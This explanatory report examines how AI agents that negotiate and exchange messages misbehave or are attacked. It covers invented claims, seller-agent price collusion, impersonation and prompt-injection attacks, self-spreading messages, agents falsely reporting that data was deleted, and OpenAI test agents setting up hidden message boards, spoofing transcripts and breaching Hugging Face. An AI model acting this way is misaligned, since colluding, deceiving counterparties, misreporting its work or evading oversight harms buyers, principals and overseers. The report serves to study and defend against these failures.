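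A safety test in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that current models resist obvious attempts to exploit a contract. But a $100 price isn't obviously exploitative to an agent whose instructions allow that price.

### Invented facts

One Project Deal participant offered a free day with her dog, and her agent discussed it at length with another employee's agent. One of the agents apologised for a slow reply and falsely blamed a move into a new home, where it said it now had an interesting chair. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The dog date went ahead, so the invention did no harm, but Anthropic counts such invented details among the risks of using a system like this without more safeguards.

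A false statement about a competitor or a delivery date would matter more. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, describes an Anthropic model running a simulated vending business. The model once falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, a claim that could help it negotiate a discount. If firm A's agent made up a rival quote of $85 and firm B's agent came down from $90 to $86, firm A would save $4,000. Firm A's manager would see only a good price, and the loss would fall on firm B, whose staff can't see the reasoning of firm A's agent.

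People at either firm could find both kinds of statement word for word in the emails, but to tell that they were false, they would need outside evidence, such as the rival's actual quote or firm B's production schedule. Agentic Commerce World can make that comparison automatically because it holds the product records. Missing or incorrect evidence was the largest cause of lost marks there, accounting for 314 of the 861 imperfect runs. That category also includes agents that only failed to look something up, so 314 is not a count of false statements agents made up.

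The damage from a false claim depends partly on whether the other agent believes it. Bansal and colleagues gave some of their simulated businesses fake awards, made-up customer reviews and scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, two smaller open models, sent more of their customers' money to businesses with fake credentials and popularity claims. When a business used prompt injection, those two models and GPT-4o often sent it every payment.

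### Sellers' agents that keep prices high

In the cases so far, the buyer was part of the conversation. Sellers' agents can also write to each other, and buyers who pay more as a result never see the messages.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, set up a market for metal with five buyers' agents and five sellers' agents, most of them running on GPT-4.1. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, the same limits as in the running example, and the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. The agents traded for 30 rounds. The sellers' agents could message each other once a round in ten sessions and not at all in another ten, and nobody told them to use the messages to fix prices.

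With the channel, the sellers asked for more than $90 on average, and their asking prices moved closer together over time. Their planning notes also contained more signs of coordination, according to a second model that graded them. Buyers paid an average of $90.52 with the channel and $87.71 without it, but this effect is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals (88.06 to 92.87, and 86.18 to 89.69) overlap. The sellers who could talk made less total profit, probably because they held out for prices that buyers refused.

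Pressure from management had a much clearer effect. When the researchers added a message from the chief executive that threatened to decommission agents with poor margins, the average price rose to $96.26. At that price, firm A would pay $6,260 more for its 1,000 units than it did at $90. In another version, the sellers' agents learned that an overseer was reading their messages and that they could lose their licences for colluding, and the price fell to $86.24. With both the threat and the overseer, the price was $96.16, only 10 cents lower than with the threat alone.

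Andon Labs ran a similar test with newer models. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, the models were buying drinks at $1.50, the proposed minimum was $2.15, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed.

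The agent gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut both competitors. This is the usual weakness of a cartel, since each member gains by cheating while the others keep their word. It gives buyers some protection, but not much if the cheating stops at one cent.

Models differ in how readily they try to collude. In Andon Labs' business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains part of the difference, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's. Newer models aren't always more prone to collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than the models before it.

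These cartels left written proposals in a mailbox, but others may leave no written record. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), pricing agents had the history of the market, including their rivals' prices, and some kept prices high without any known formula for doing so. Prices moved close to the competitive level when the same broad class of models was used with a different setup for presenting the history and choosing the price. Knowing which model a seller uses is therefore not enough to predict whether it will keep prices high. An auditor who read all the mail of the sellers that kept prices high would find no agreement, because they had only watched each other's prices.

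There is field evidence that pricing software can raise prices, though it concerns programs older than language models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose in two-firm local markets where both firms had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. Those programs may have needed a long time to learn to raise margins. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that earlier learning algorithms often required lengthy training and that competitors could exploit them, and that both barriers are lower for language models.

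High prices also seem to depend on who else is in the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two language-model agents colluded readily, but that pairing one with a program that learns by trial and error prevented collusion. The language model set prices to signal cooperation, but the other program couldn't interpret them. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, a mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude sellers got an average of $89.37, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 sellers alone, though the intervals around these averages overlap too. Most experiments on pricing algorithms have only two sellers, and both economic theory and tests with human players suggest that collusion gets harder as more firms compete.

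## How do leaks, false claims and attacks pass from one agent to the next?

If firm A's agent reveals its price limit to firm B's agent, the leak may spread further. Firm B's agent has its own contacts, memory and tools, so it can pass on whatever it receives, including secrets, false claims and instructions. In early 2026, two groups of researchers studied how this happens by attacking agents that were already running.

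For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw software and gave them email accounts and access to Discord, a chat platform. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who was both its principal and its operator. Over two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper reports eleven case studies and several failed attacks.

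The researchers did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns that the software isn't meant for several users at once and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to an agent's chat channels. They also gave the agents more control over their machines than the default settings allow. The cases therefore show that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often. Firm A could follow only part of OpenClaw's advice, because its purchasing agent has to read email from suppliers it has never dealt with, and anyone can write to it.

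Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on OpenAI models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class. A timer started each agent every few minutes, and the agent could then post in a forum, send direct messages, pay other agents or trade goods. The agents had been running this way for weeks before the tests. The report describes individual cases and gives no failure rates.

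### Answering the wrong person

A leak can start when an agent answers a stranger. A researcher contacted Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to complain about a lost email. The researcher insisted that time was short and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned a file with the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text too, Ash sent the contents of nine unrelated emails.

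Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, where the researchers had planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. When a researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it unredacted. In the same way, firm A's agent could refuse to tell firm B its price limit and then forward an internal email thread in which the manager had written "$100 at most". The manager could find the forwarded thread in the agent's sent mail, but only if she had a reason to look.

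Shapira and colleagues blame these leaks partly on the fact that the agents had no reliable way to tell whom they serve. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, most recent or most forceful. An agent's instructions can name its owner, but the agent still has to decide whether each message came from that person.

A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where Ash and the researcher had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't belong to its owner and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had none of the earlier conversation in its context. There Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and reassigned administrative access as the researcher asked. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

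Ash's standing instructions could have included its owner's permanent ID, which Shapira and colleagues suggest as a partial fix within Discord. This fix would be harder for firm A, whose purchase starts in email, moves to chat and ends with a webhook. Each channel uses a different kind of address or account, and an agent that became suspicious of a sender during the emails could start the chat without that suspicion in its context.

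### Messages that spread themselves

In the cases so far, an attacker had to persuade each agent separately. Microsoft's researchers instead sent a single message to one agent. That agent disclosed private data about its principal, picked another agent from the platform's directory and forwarded the message, and the next agent did the same. All six agents in the test group passed it on.

The message returned to the first agent after six transfers and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' principals had to pay for. The researchers did nothing after sending the first message, and each agent picked its own next target.

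*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft article, states that single messages spread through more than 100 agents. The original report describes spread through six agents, more than 100 model calls and a platform of more than 100 agents, so the later figure may come from mixing up these numbers.

A tester could reproduce part of this attack by sending the message to one agent and checking whether it discloses its principal's data and tries to forward the text, though this wouldn't reproduce the loop or the bill. Microsoft Research's claim that nobody could reproduce any of its attacks by testing agents in isolation therefore seems too strong here. Huang and colleagues also contrast Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance in the Magentic Marketplace simulation with GPT-5's trouble on the network, but both the model and the setting differ, so the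 comparison can't show that joining a network made any model weaker.

An instruction can also spread more slowly, through a document. One researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a set of rules for its Discord server, and Ash saved a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added harmful instructions. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash then removed people from the server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

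Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. Shapira and colleagues report that Jarvis received the link but don't say whether it obeyed the rules, so this case shows that an attacker's document can reach a second agent but doesn't show that it can control one. The case would also be hard to investigate because the chat log would contain only a link. An auditor who opened it a month later would find the latest version of the rules, which might differ from the one Ash had read.

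*AutoRedClaw* (2026), a study that automates attacks on OpenClaw and similar software, separately scores attempts to plant an instruction in an agent's memory and attempts to exploit it later. On OpenClaw, these attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time at the planting stage and 66.7% at the later stage, when the agent relied on the poisoned memory. On Nanobot, another agent program, the rates were 23.8% and 69.0%.

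These are success rates for deliberate attacks, so they don't predict how many ordinary emails would corrupt an agent's memory. They suggest that planting the instruction is the harder part. If someone planted a false note about firm B's prices in March and firm A's agent used it in May, an investigator who read only May's emails would miss the cause.

### False claims that gather support

A false claim can spread even if the claim itself gives no agent an instruction. A researcher posing as Ash's owner told Ash that a named person was planning to harm him and others, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list. Within minutes, several people had written to the researcher asking about the message. This test took place after the main two weeks. The case is fairly hopeful because the warning went to people, and some of them questioned it.

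On Microsoft's platform, where the readers were other agents, the researchers got a well-regarded agent to post a false accusation against another agent, then nudged a few more to upvote it and comment. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of them, and others made up details to support the accusation. One agent objected to the thread and got more downvotes than upvotes.

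Some of the early comments came from agents that the researchers had nudged. Microsoft doesn't say how many, so the 299 comments don't measure spontaneous support. But an outsider who opened the thread would have seen dozens of agents agreeing and might have assumed that each had its own evidence. The principal of the agent that posted the accusation had neither written nor approved it. Nothing in the thread led back to the researchers, who never posted in it.

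The researchers also found a way to exploit the normally good precaution of asking someone else to confirm a claim. They registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the same target about an invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. Microsoft reports that "many" of the targeted agents complied, but doesn't give a number.

Within eight seconds, one target agent received three messages from the attackers, supposedly from three separate colleagues. It replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and number of messages. Another target added text from the attackers to its own standing instructions. Neither agent's principal knew what had happened. A person might have found the timing of the three messages suspicious, and the platform had the timestamps needed to detect it.

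An agent can reach the right conclusion using a weak check. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over his email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. They then treated each other's agreement as further reassurance. Firm A's agent would make the same mistake if it checked a suspicious email from firm B by replying to it.

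False claims can also lead an agent to sell at a loss. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 agents bargain over coffee beans worth $4 each to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so any price in between benefited both. In 1,000 rounds without special tactics, every deal stayed in that range. The researchers then gave the buyers' agents far-fetched arguments a model had generated from Wikipedia articles, such as made-up legal rules and technical limits on what they could pay, and some sellers' agents accepted less than $4.

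If firm B's agent fell for a claim like this, it might sell below its $80 limit. Huang and colleagues think these arguments work because training and testing focus on tricks that would fool people. A human seller would probably dismiss a made-up treaty on the price of beans, so nobody thinks to train a model to resist one. That explanation is plausible, but their bargaining test shows only that the arguments sometimes work.

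### Intermediaries that hide the sender

In another Microsoft test, an agent called Bob held sensitive details about its principal, including a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker gave another agent, Charlie, a plausible reason to ask Bob about its work and report back, and never wrote to Bob directly.

Charlie did not forward the attacker's message. It wrote its own, a friendly offer of help with several questions, which made no mention of the attacker. Over five messages Bob disclosed all four kinds of information, and Charlie passed them on. Each party's own records would give a different picture of what had happened:

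| Whose records | What they would show |
|---|---|
| Bob's principal | Helpful questions from Charlie and Bob's answers |
| Charlie's principal | The attacker's request, the conversation with Bob and the report back |
| The attacker | One request and one report |
| The platform | All of these messages, if someone connects them |

Microsoft Research says that the pattern is visible only to someone who traces messages across the whole network. With one intermediary, though, Charlie's messages would be enough to reveal it. But Charlie's principal did not know about the exchange, and Bob's principal might not be able to see Charlie's records. With two or three intermediaries, no single agent's messages would contain the whole chain, and investigators would have to work backwards from one agent to the next.

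The rewording also makes the chain harder to find by searching. Microsoft's self-spreading message left copies, so an investigator who had one could search for others, but a search of Bob's messages for the attacker's words would probably find nothing. The order and timing of the contacts would be more useful to an investigator. A stranger wrote to Charlie, Charlie began questioning Bob, and Charlie then wrote to the stranger. An investigator could use this pattern to decide where to look, but it wouldn't prove wrongdoing, because many honest requests follow the same order, such as when firm A's agent asks a distributor's agent to check the stock at firm B.

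Like Charlie, other agents on the platform passed on private information. They sent the attacker summaries of private messages from their contacts, one of them within seconds. Some also forwarded made-up security alerts to their human principals, so the false claims reached people the attacker had never contacted.

People and agents can lose track of who sent what even when nobody is trying to hide it. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent called Flux mistook its own earlier Discord posts for messages from a second copy of itself. It posted its source code publicly so the two "copies" could compare. Ash worked out what was happening but didn't step in, and the confusion lasted about six minutes.

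On another occasion, Flux and Ash kept replying to each other, with a user prompting them to continue every few messages. The agents' owner thought they were stuck in an endless loop, panicked and shut Flux down. People who read agent logs could make the same mistake, because an exchange that looks automatic may have a person behind it.

### Claims of work that was never done

An agent can also pass on a false report about its own actions. A researcher emailed the agent Ash a secret and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its local email setup and announced that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

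In a later case, a researcher complained that Ash had named them in a public post. Ash removed the names from its memory files and assured the researcher that the record was gone, but the names were still in the context of its current session. Another researcher noticed this when Ash acknowledged in a private conversation that it knew the person. In Microsoft's test with the three fake accounts, one agent similarly reported that it had already completed a check, but the system's logs contained no evidence that it had.

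The owner could catch Ash's first mistake because he could open the mailbox. Such mistakes are much harder to catch when the agents belong to different firms. Suppose firm A's agent accidentally emails firm A's price history to firm B and asks firm B's agent to delete it. Firm B's agent replies that it has done so, and firm A's agent records the matter as closed. Nobody at firm A can check firm B's systems, so firm A's records now contain a claim that only firm B could confirm.

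An agent's reply can be accurate and still leave out something harmful that happened during the task. In a test from *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026), a user asked an OpenClaw agent to check the style of a blog post. The agent used a checking tool that had a hidden malicious function and returned a sensible summary of the post's readability, but secrets ended up in a report file during the same run. In another test, the agent's report on the health of a web server looked normal, but the agent had also created an unsafe scheduled task.

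These examples aren't typical runs, because the researchers chose them for attacks that had worked well without being obvious. But anyone who read only the agent's final reply would have missed both problems. To find them, a person would have had to check which files the agent had written.

### Agents that refused, and warned others

The agents also resisted some attacks. A researcher tried to get one agent to broadcast a message telling other agents to disclose identifying information. The agent decoded the hidden part of the message, recognised its purpose and refused. It also refused a version of the instructions placed in an image. Ash would not send an email with a forged sender address, even when a researcher called it a harmless exercise. This was the day before Ash handed over the 124 email records, according to the study's dated logs. Ash seems to have recognised a harmful request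 more easily when it sounded like fraud than when it sounded like office work.

Two agents with the same model can also respond differently. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira promised to refuse such requests in future.

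Shapira and colleagues searched Mira's memory files for that promise and didn't find it. Once the conversation dropped out of Mira's context, the agent might well have complied again. Mira's owner could have read the exchange and reasonably concluded that the problem was solved.

Caution spread further on Microsoft's platform. A few agents began to post security warnings, including one that had no instructions on security beyond a general line about protecting its principal's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

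This is encouraging, but Microsoft did not compare the platform with one that lacked the manifesto, so it's hard to tell how much the manifesto contributed. The agents had also seen weeks of other messages, including discussions of the attacks themselves. And the warnings reached other agents by the same route as the false accusation, with nothing to mark either as more reliable.

A warning can also be wrong. After Ash wrote publicly about the deleted secret, an agent outside the lab put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft. The charge was false, because the researcher who owned the secret had asked for the deletion and confirmed it twice. If purchasing agents shared warnings about suppliers, firm B could lose orders because of a mistake like this and never find out why.

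### Email attacks on widely used products

Security researchers have found similar weaknesses in products that ordinary firms use. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email make the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot send out an organisation's data without any action by the user. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

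The fix did not end the problem. In December 2026, Antipov reported in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that researchers had found three more flaws in the same product that an email could trigger without the user opening it. Shapira and colleagues regard prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. A patch can close one route by which an email causes a leak, but other messages can still mislead the model.

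The security company Radware found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can search a user's inbox. A single email could make the agent send inbox data to an attacker. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains that the data left directly from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's defences nor their company's could detect the leak. If firm A had used the product, its IT team could have found the attacker's email in the mailbox afterwards, but a system monitoring firm A's network for outgoing data would have had nothing to detect.

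Radware later found a flaw, which it called ZombieAgent, that more closely resembled Microsoft's self-spreading message. It affected the feature that connects ChatGPT to services such as Gmail. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, an attacker could have used it to steal data, plant a lasting instruction in ChatGPT's memory or spread the attack from the victim's inbox. TechRadar doesn't report that anyone did so. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025 without saying how.

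In a case from September 2026, Check Point, another security company, showed that agents working for two different ChatGPT accounts could leave text for each other in an internal service that OpenAI used for installing software. In its demonstration, the victim's agent fetched data from the victim's Gmail account and left it there for the attacker's session to collect, while answering the victim's question as usual. The victim's mailbox would have contained no message to the attacker, because the data travelled through a service not meant for messages. OpenAI has closed that route, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

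## Do agents set up message channels that nobody gave them?

OpenAI's agents set up their own message channels in 2026. Some left messages for each other in an internal store of software packages, and others wrote on public wikis. In the best-documented case, in July, about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

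Two reports published on 26 August describe what people could see of this exchange. One is by OpenAI, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

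### A board that people had already seen

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents. In OpenAI's own testing, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for another way to pass. Their sandboxes could all reach the same package store, so one agent could leave text there for others to find.

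Agents were doing this before the July test. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for the store, so the agent could leave the note without breaking into anything.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note | Nothing, as far as the reports show |
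| About 26 May | Used the store to reach the internet | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and getting forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | An alert led responders to the board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Crashed the store through heavy use | Responders found that agents had administrator access, and rebuilt the store |
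| 8 July | Started a new board in the rebuilt store | Nothing, as far as the reports show |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Made unusual requests with internal accounts | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later |
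| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and disabled 311 parts of the store that they had used for messages |

The automatic alerts came from side effects, such as the network scan and the crash. None came from the messages, although OpenAI ran the system that held them. Firm A's manager also had no alert until the invoice arrived.

But people at OpenAI did find the board two weeks before the attack began. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face 69 days after the first note, and about 55 days after somebody at the company had seen an agent using the board. More logging would not have fixed the problem OpenAI describes, which is that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realize the board existed, or understand what it meant, even after the July outage.

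OpenAI says the automated monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate with hindsight, and an earlier alert might have been handled the same way as the one on 27 June. The change to the default response looks more useful. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test kept running unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also making unauthorised coordination between agents a trigger for escalation, and it has removed the package store from the environment where the agents worked.

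In an earlier repair, after the July outage, OpenAI withdrew the shared login and blocked the routes that agents had abused. The first agents in the new round of tests started on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours some were writing to each other in the store again by a different method. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the earlier board existed, so they may have learned the habit there.

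Hugging Face had its own records, but it and OpenAI each knew only part of what had happened until they compared notes. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It could tell that the attacker was an autonomous agent, but not whose. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an attacker had taken them.

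### Reconstructing 70,000 messages

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the main board. Most were fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit the board's size limit. Once the fragments were rejoined, there were about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, plus a few thousand others that were harder to classify.

The messages were in clipped English full of abbreviations and made-up names. The Indian Express gives OpenAI's translation of one: "Everyone, please pause while I prepare a way to copy the data out." In principle, agents could also hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. These agents did not do this, but investigators still found their messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

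That context came from about 1,300 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent reasoned and did. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those. To check how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it because many had gaps.

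Nobody could read all this in six days, so Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000, or nearly $6 per message or file. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators caught several errors by the reading agents, expect that there are more, and say they cannot rule out that the model misled them. Their counts and the main sequence of events are fairly reliable, because they can be checked against the board and OpenAI's report. The agents' motives are less certain. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to find the answers online, while Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, an AI reader classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents'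 attempts, so the two accounts may differ mostly in emphasis.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read them for signs of cheating, and some learned to make a transcript show a false result. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, and every case was a small, obvious test. OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different logs, and neither report explains which logs it means.

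The names on the messages were also unreliable. Agents chose their own names, and one accidentally posted under another's, which set off an action nobody had intended. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so others could check who had written them. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had signed 429 messages, under 1% of the total. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

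A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. One remarked that there was no user to notify. Some agents did hold back, though. One that could use an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board first, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

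### Messages on public wikis

On 4 September 2026, four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had searched the internet for signs that agents were communicating through public websites, and found them on DSE Wiki, an old German site. According to Lacsina's *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, the wiki had received about ten edits in 20 years. After 11 May it received more than 15,000.

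These agents were taking a test of web research. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, says they had "(supposedly) controlled access" to the web. The agents used the wiki to share answers. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that they also posted about how to get out of their restricted environment and impersonate the site's moderators.

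Anyone with a browser could read these messages. The first person known to have acted on them was the wiki's administrator, who took them for spam. For five days the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The agents noticed that the deletions went in alphabetical order and named some new pages so that they would come last. OpenAI could have stopped the agents. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the company knew about the wiki for weeks before the story broke but kept quiet about it.

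Unlike OpenAI's investigators, the researchers had the messages but no transcripts, so they had to infer who had written them. About half of the accounts had names that seemed to refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server information linked much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud service. These clues suggest a link to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name and many companies rent Microsoft's servers. OpenAI has since acknowledged the German wiki, which settles the question for that site. The posts carried 3,700 different names, but the number of agents is still unclear because one agent could have used several names, or several agents could have shared one.

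The evidence from other sites is thinner. A volunteer group has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers mostly couldn't tell which company's agents had written them. Fortune (2026) describes close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher built, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. The university's public traffic log recorded the requests, including the agents' search queries and somebody's access key.

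Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, expects agents to build their own communication systems increasingly often as they become more capable (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). He may be right, but these cases can't establish a trend. The confirmed ones involve a single company over a few months, and the volunteers began looking for more only after the German wiki became public, so the count was bound to rise.

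### A swarm with an open board

Google DeepMind, by contrast, gave 100 agents a message board, a shared library of knowledge and direct messages to use while working on mathematical conjectures. The Indian Express describes the study, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, from September 2026.

Within an hour, some agents had found a way to cheat. One trick was to turn an unsolved conjecture into a trivially true statement and "prove" that instead. The method spread at once through the library and direct messages. As the supply of unsolved conjectures shrank, a few agents began to object. They checked fraudulent proofs, warned others, organised boycotts, filed formal complaints and proposed fixes to the test. They used the same channels that had spread the cheat, without prompting from people.

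The DeepMind researchers conclude that taking away agents' legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". They recommend giving agents monitored channels that are attractive enough that the agents will use them.

Their study can't show this by itself, because every agent in it had the board. To test the claim, researchers would need to run the same agents on the same problems with and without a board, then search every shared system for stray messages. They should probably add a third version in which agents that post a cheat on the board get shut down, because agents may favor an open board only as long as they aren't penalized for using it.

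OpenAI's case provides some support. When the company closed one improvised channel, the agents set up another within a day of restarting. But they also had impossible tasks, fewer safeguards and, in some cases, enough budget to run for days, and any of these could explain why they kept looking. OpenAI's own explanation partly supports the opposite view. It had trained its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvising channels when the tool was missing. If so, giving the models a channel in training helped lead them to improvise their own later.

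A better argument for the open board is that people know where it is, whether or not it prevents back-channels. DeepMind's researchers could look in the places where the cheat and the complaints about it appeared, while OpenAI's investigators had to find the agents' board before they could read it. The formal complaints are also encouraging, given that none of OpenAI's agents told a person. An address for reporting problems would take an operator little effort to set up, and at least some agents seem willing to use one.

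### Would two firms' agents do this?

The agents of firm A and firm B have less reason to invent a channel, since they already have email. Their firms also want different prices. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents ran on a single research model, all of them were taking the same test, and one good trick could have helped them all. They often called each other peers and shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. A purchasing agent that shared information this way with a supplier's agent would negotiate badly, but we have no evidence on whether running on the same model is enough to make agents do this.

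The number of agents also mattered, since OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands and only about 1,200 used the main board. Agents were more likely to take part when the task was harder and they could reason for longer. Two agents handling a routine order for 1,000 parts work under very different conditions. OpenAI also found that its standard ChatGPT settings can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is good for customers, but the test measured break-ins, so it doesn't show how often a customer's agent would leave a message somewhere unexpected.

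The response to an obstacle could carry over. Suppose firm B's spam filter starts to block emails from firm A's agent, and both agents can edit a shared spreadsheet of delivery dates. Firm A's agent might put its $90 offer in a comment on the spreadsheet, and firm B's agent might accept it there. Neither would have broken into anything or tried to hide. But if the firms archive only email, chat and webhooks, their archives would not include the exchange in which the agents agreed on the price.

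None of the reports describes agents at two firms setting up a message channel that nobody gave them. The nearest case is Check Point's demonstration with two ChatGPT accounts, but security researchers set that up on purpose, so it doesn't show whether agents would look for such a route themselves. Firm A's IT team can still take the simple precaution of listing every place where its agent can write and an outsider can read, which will probably include more than its messaging tools.

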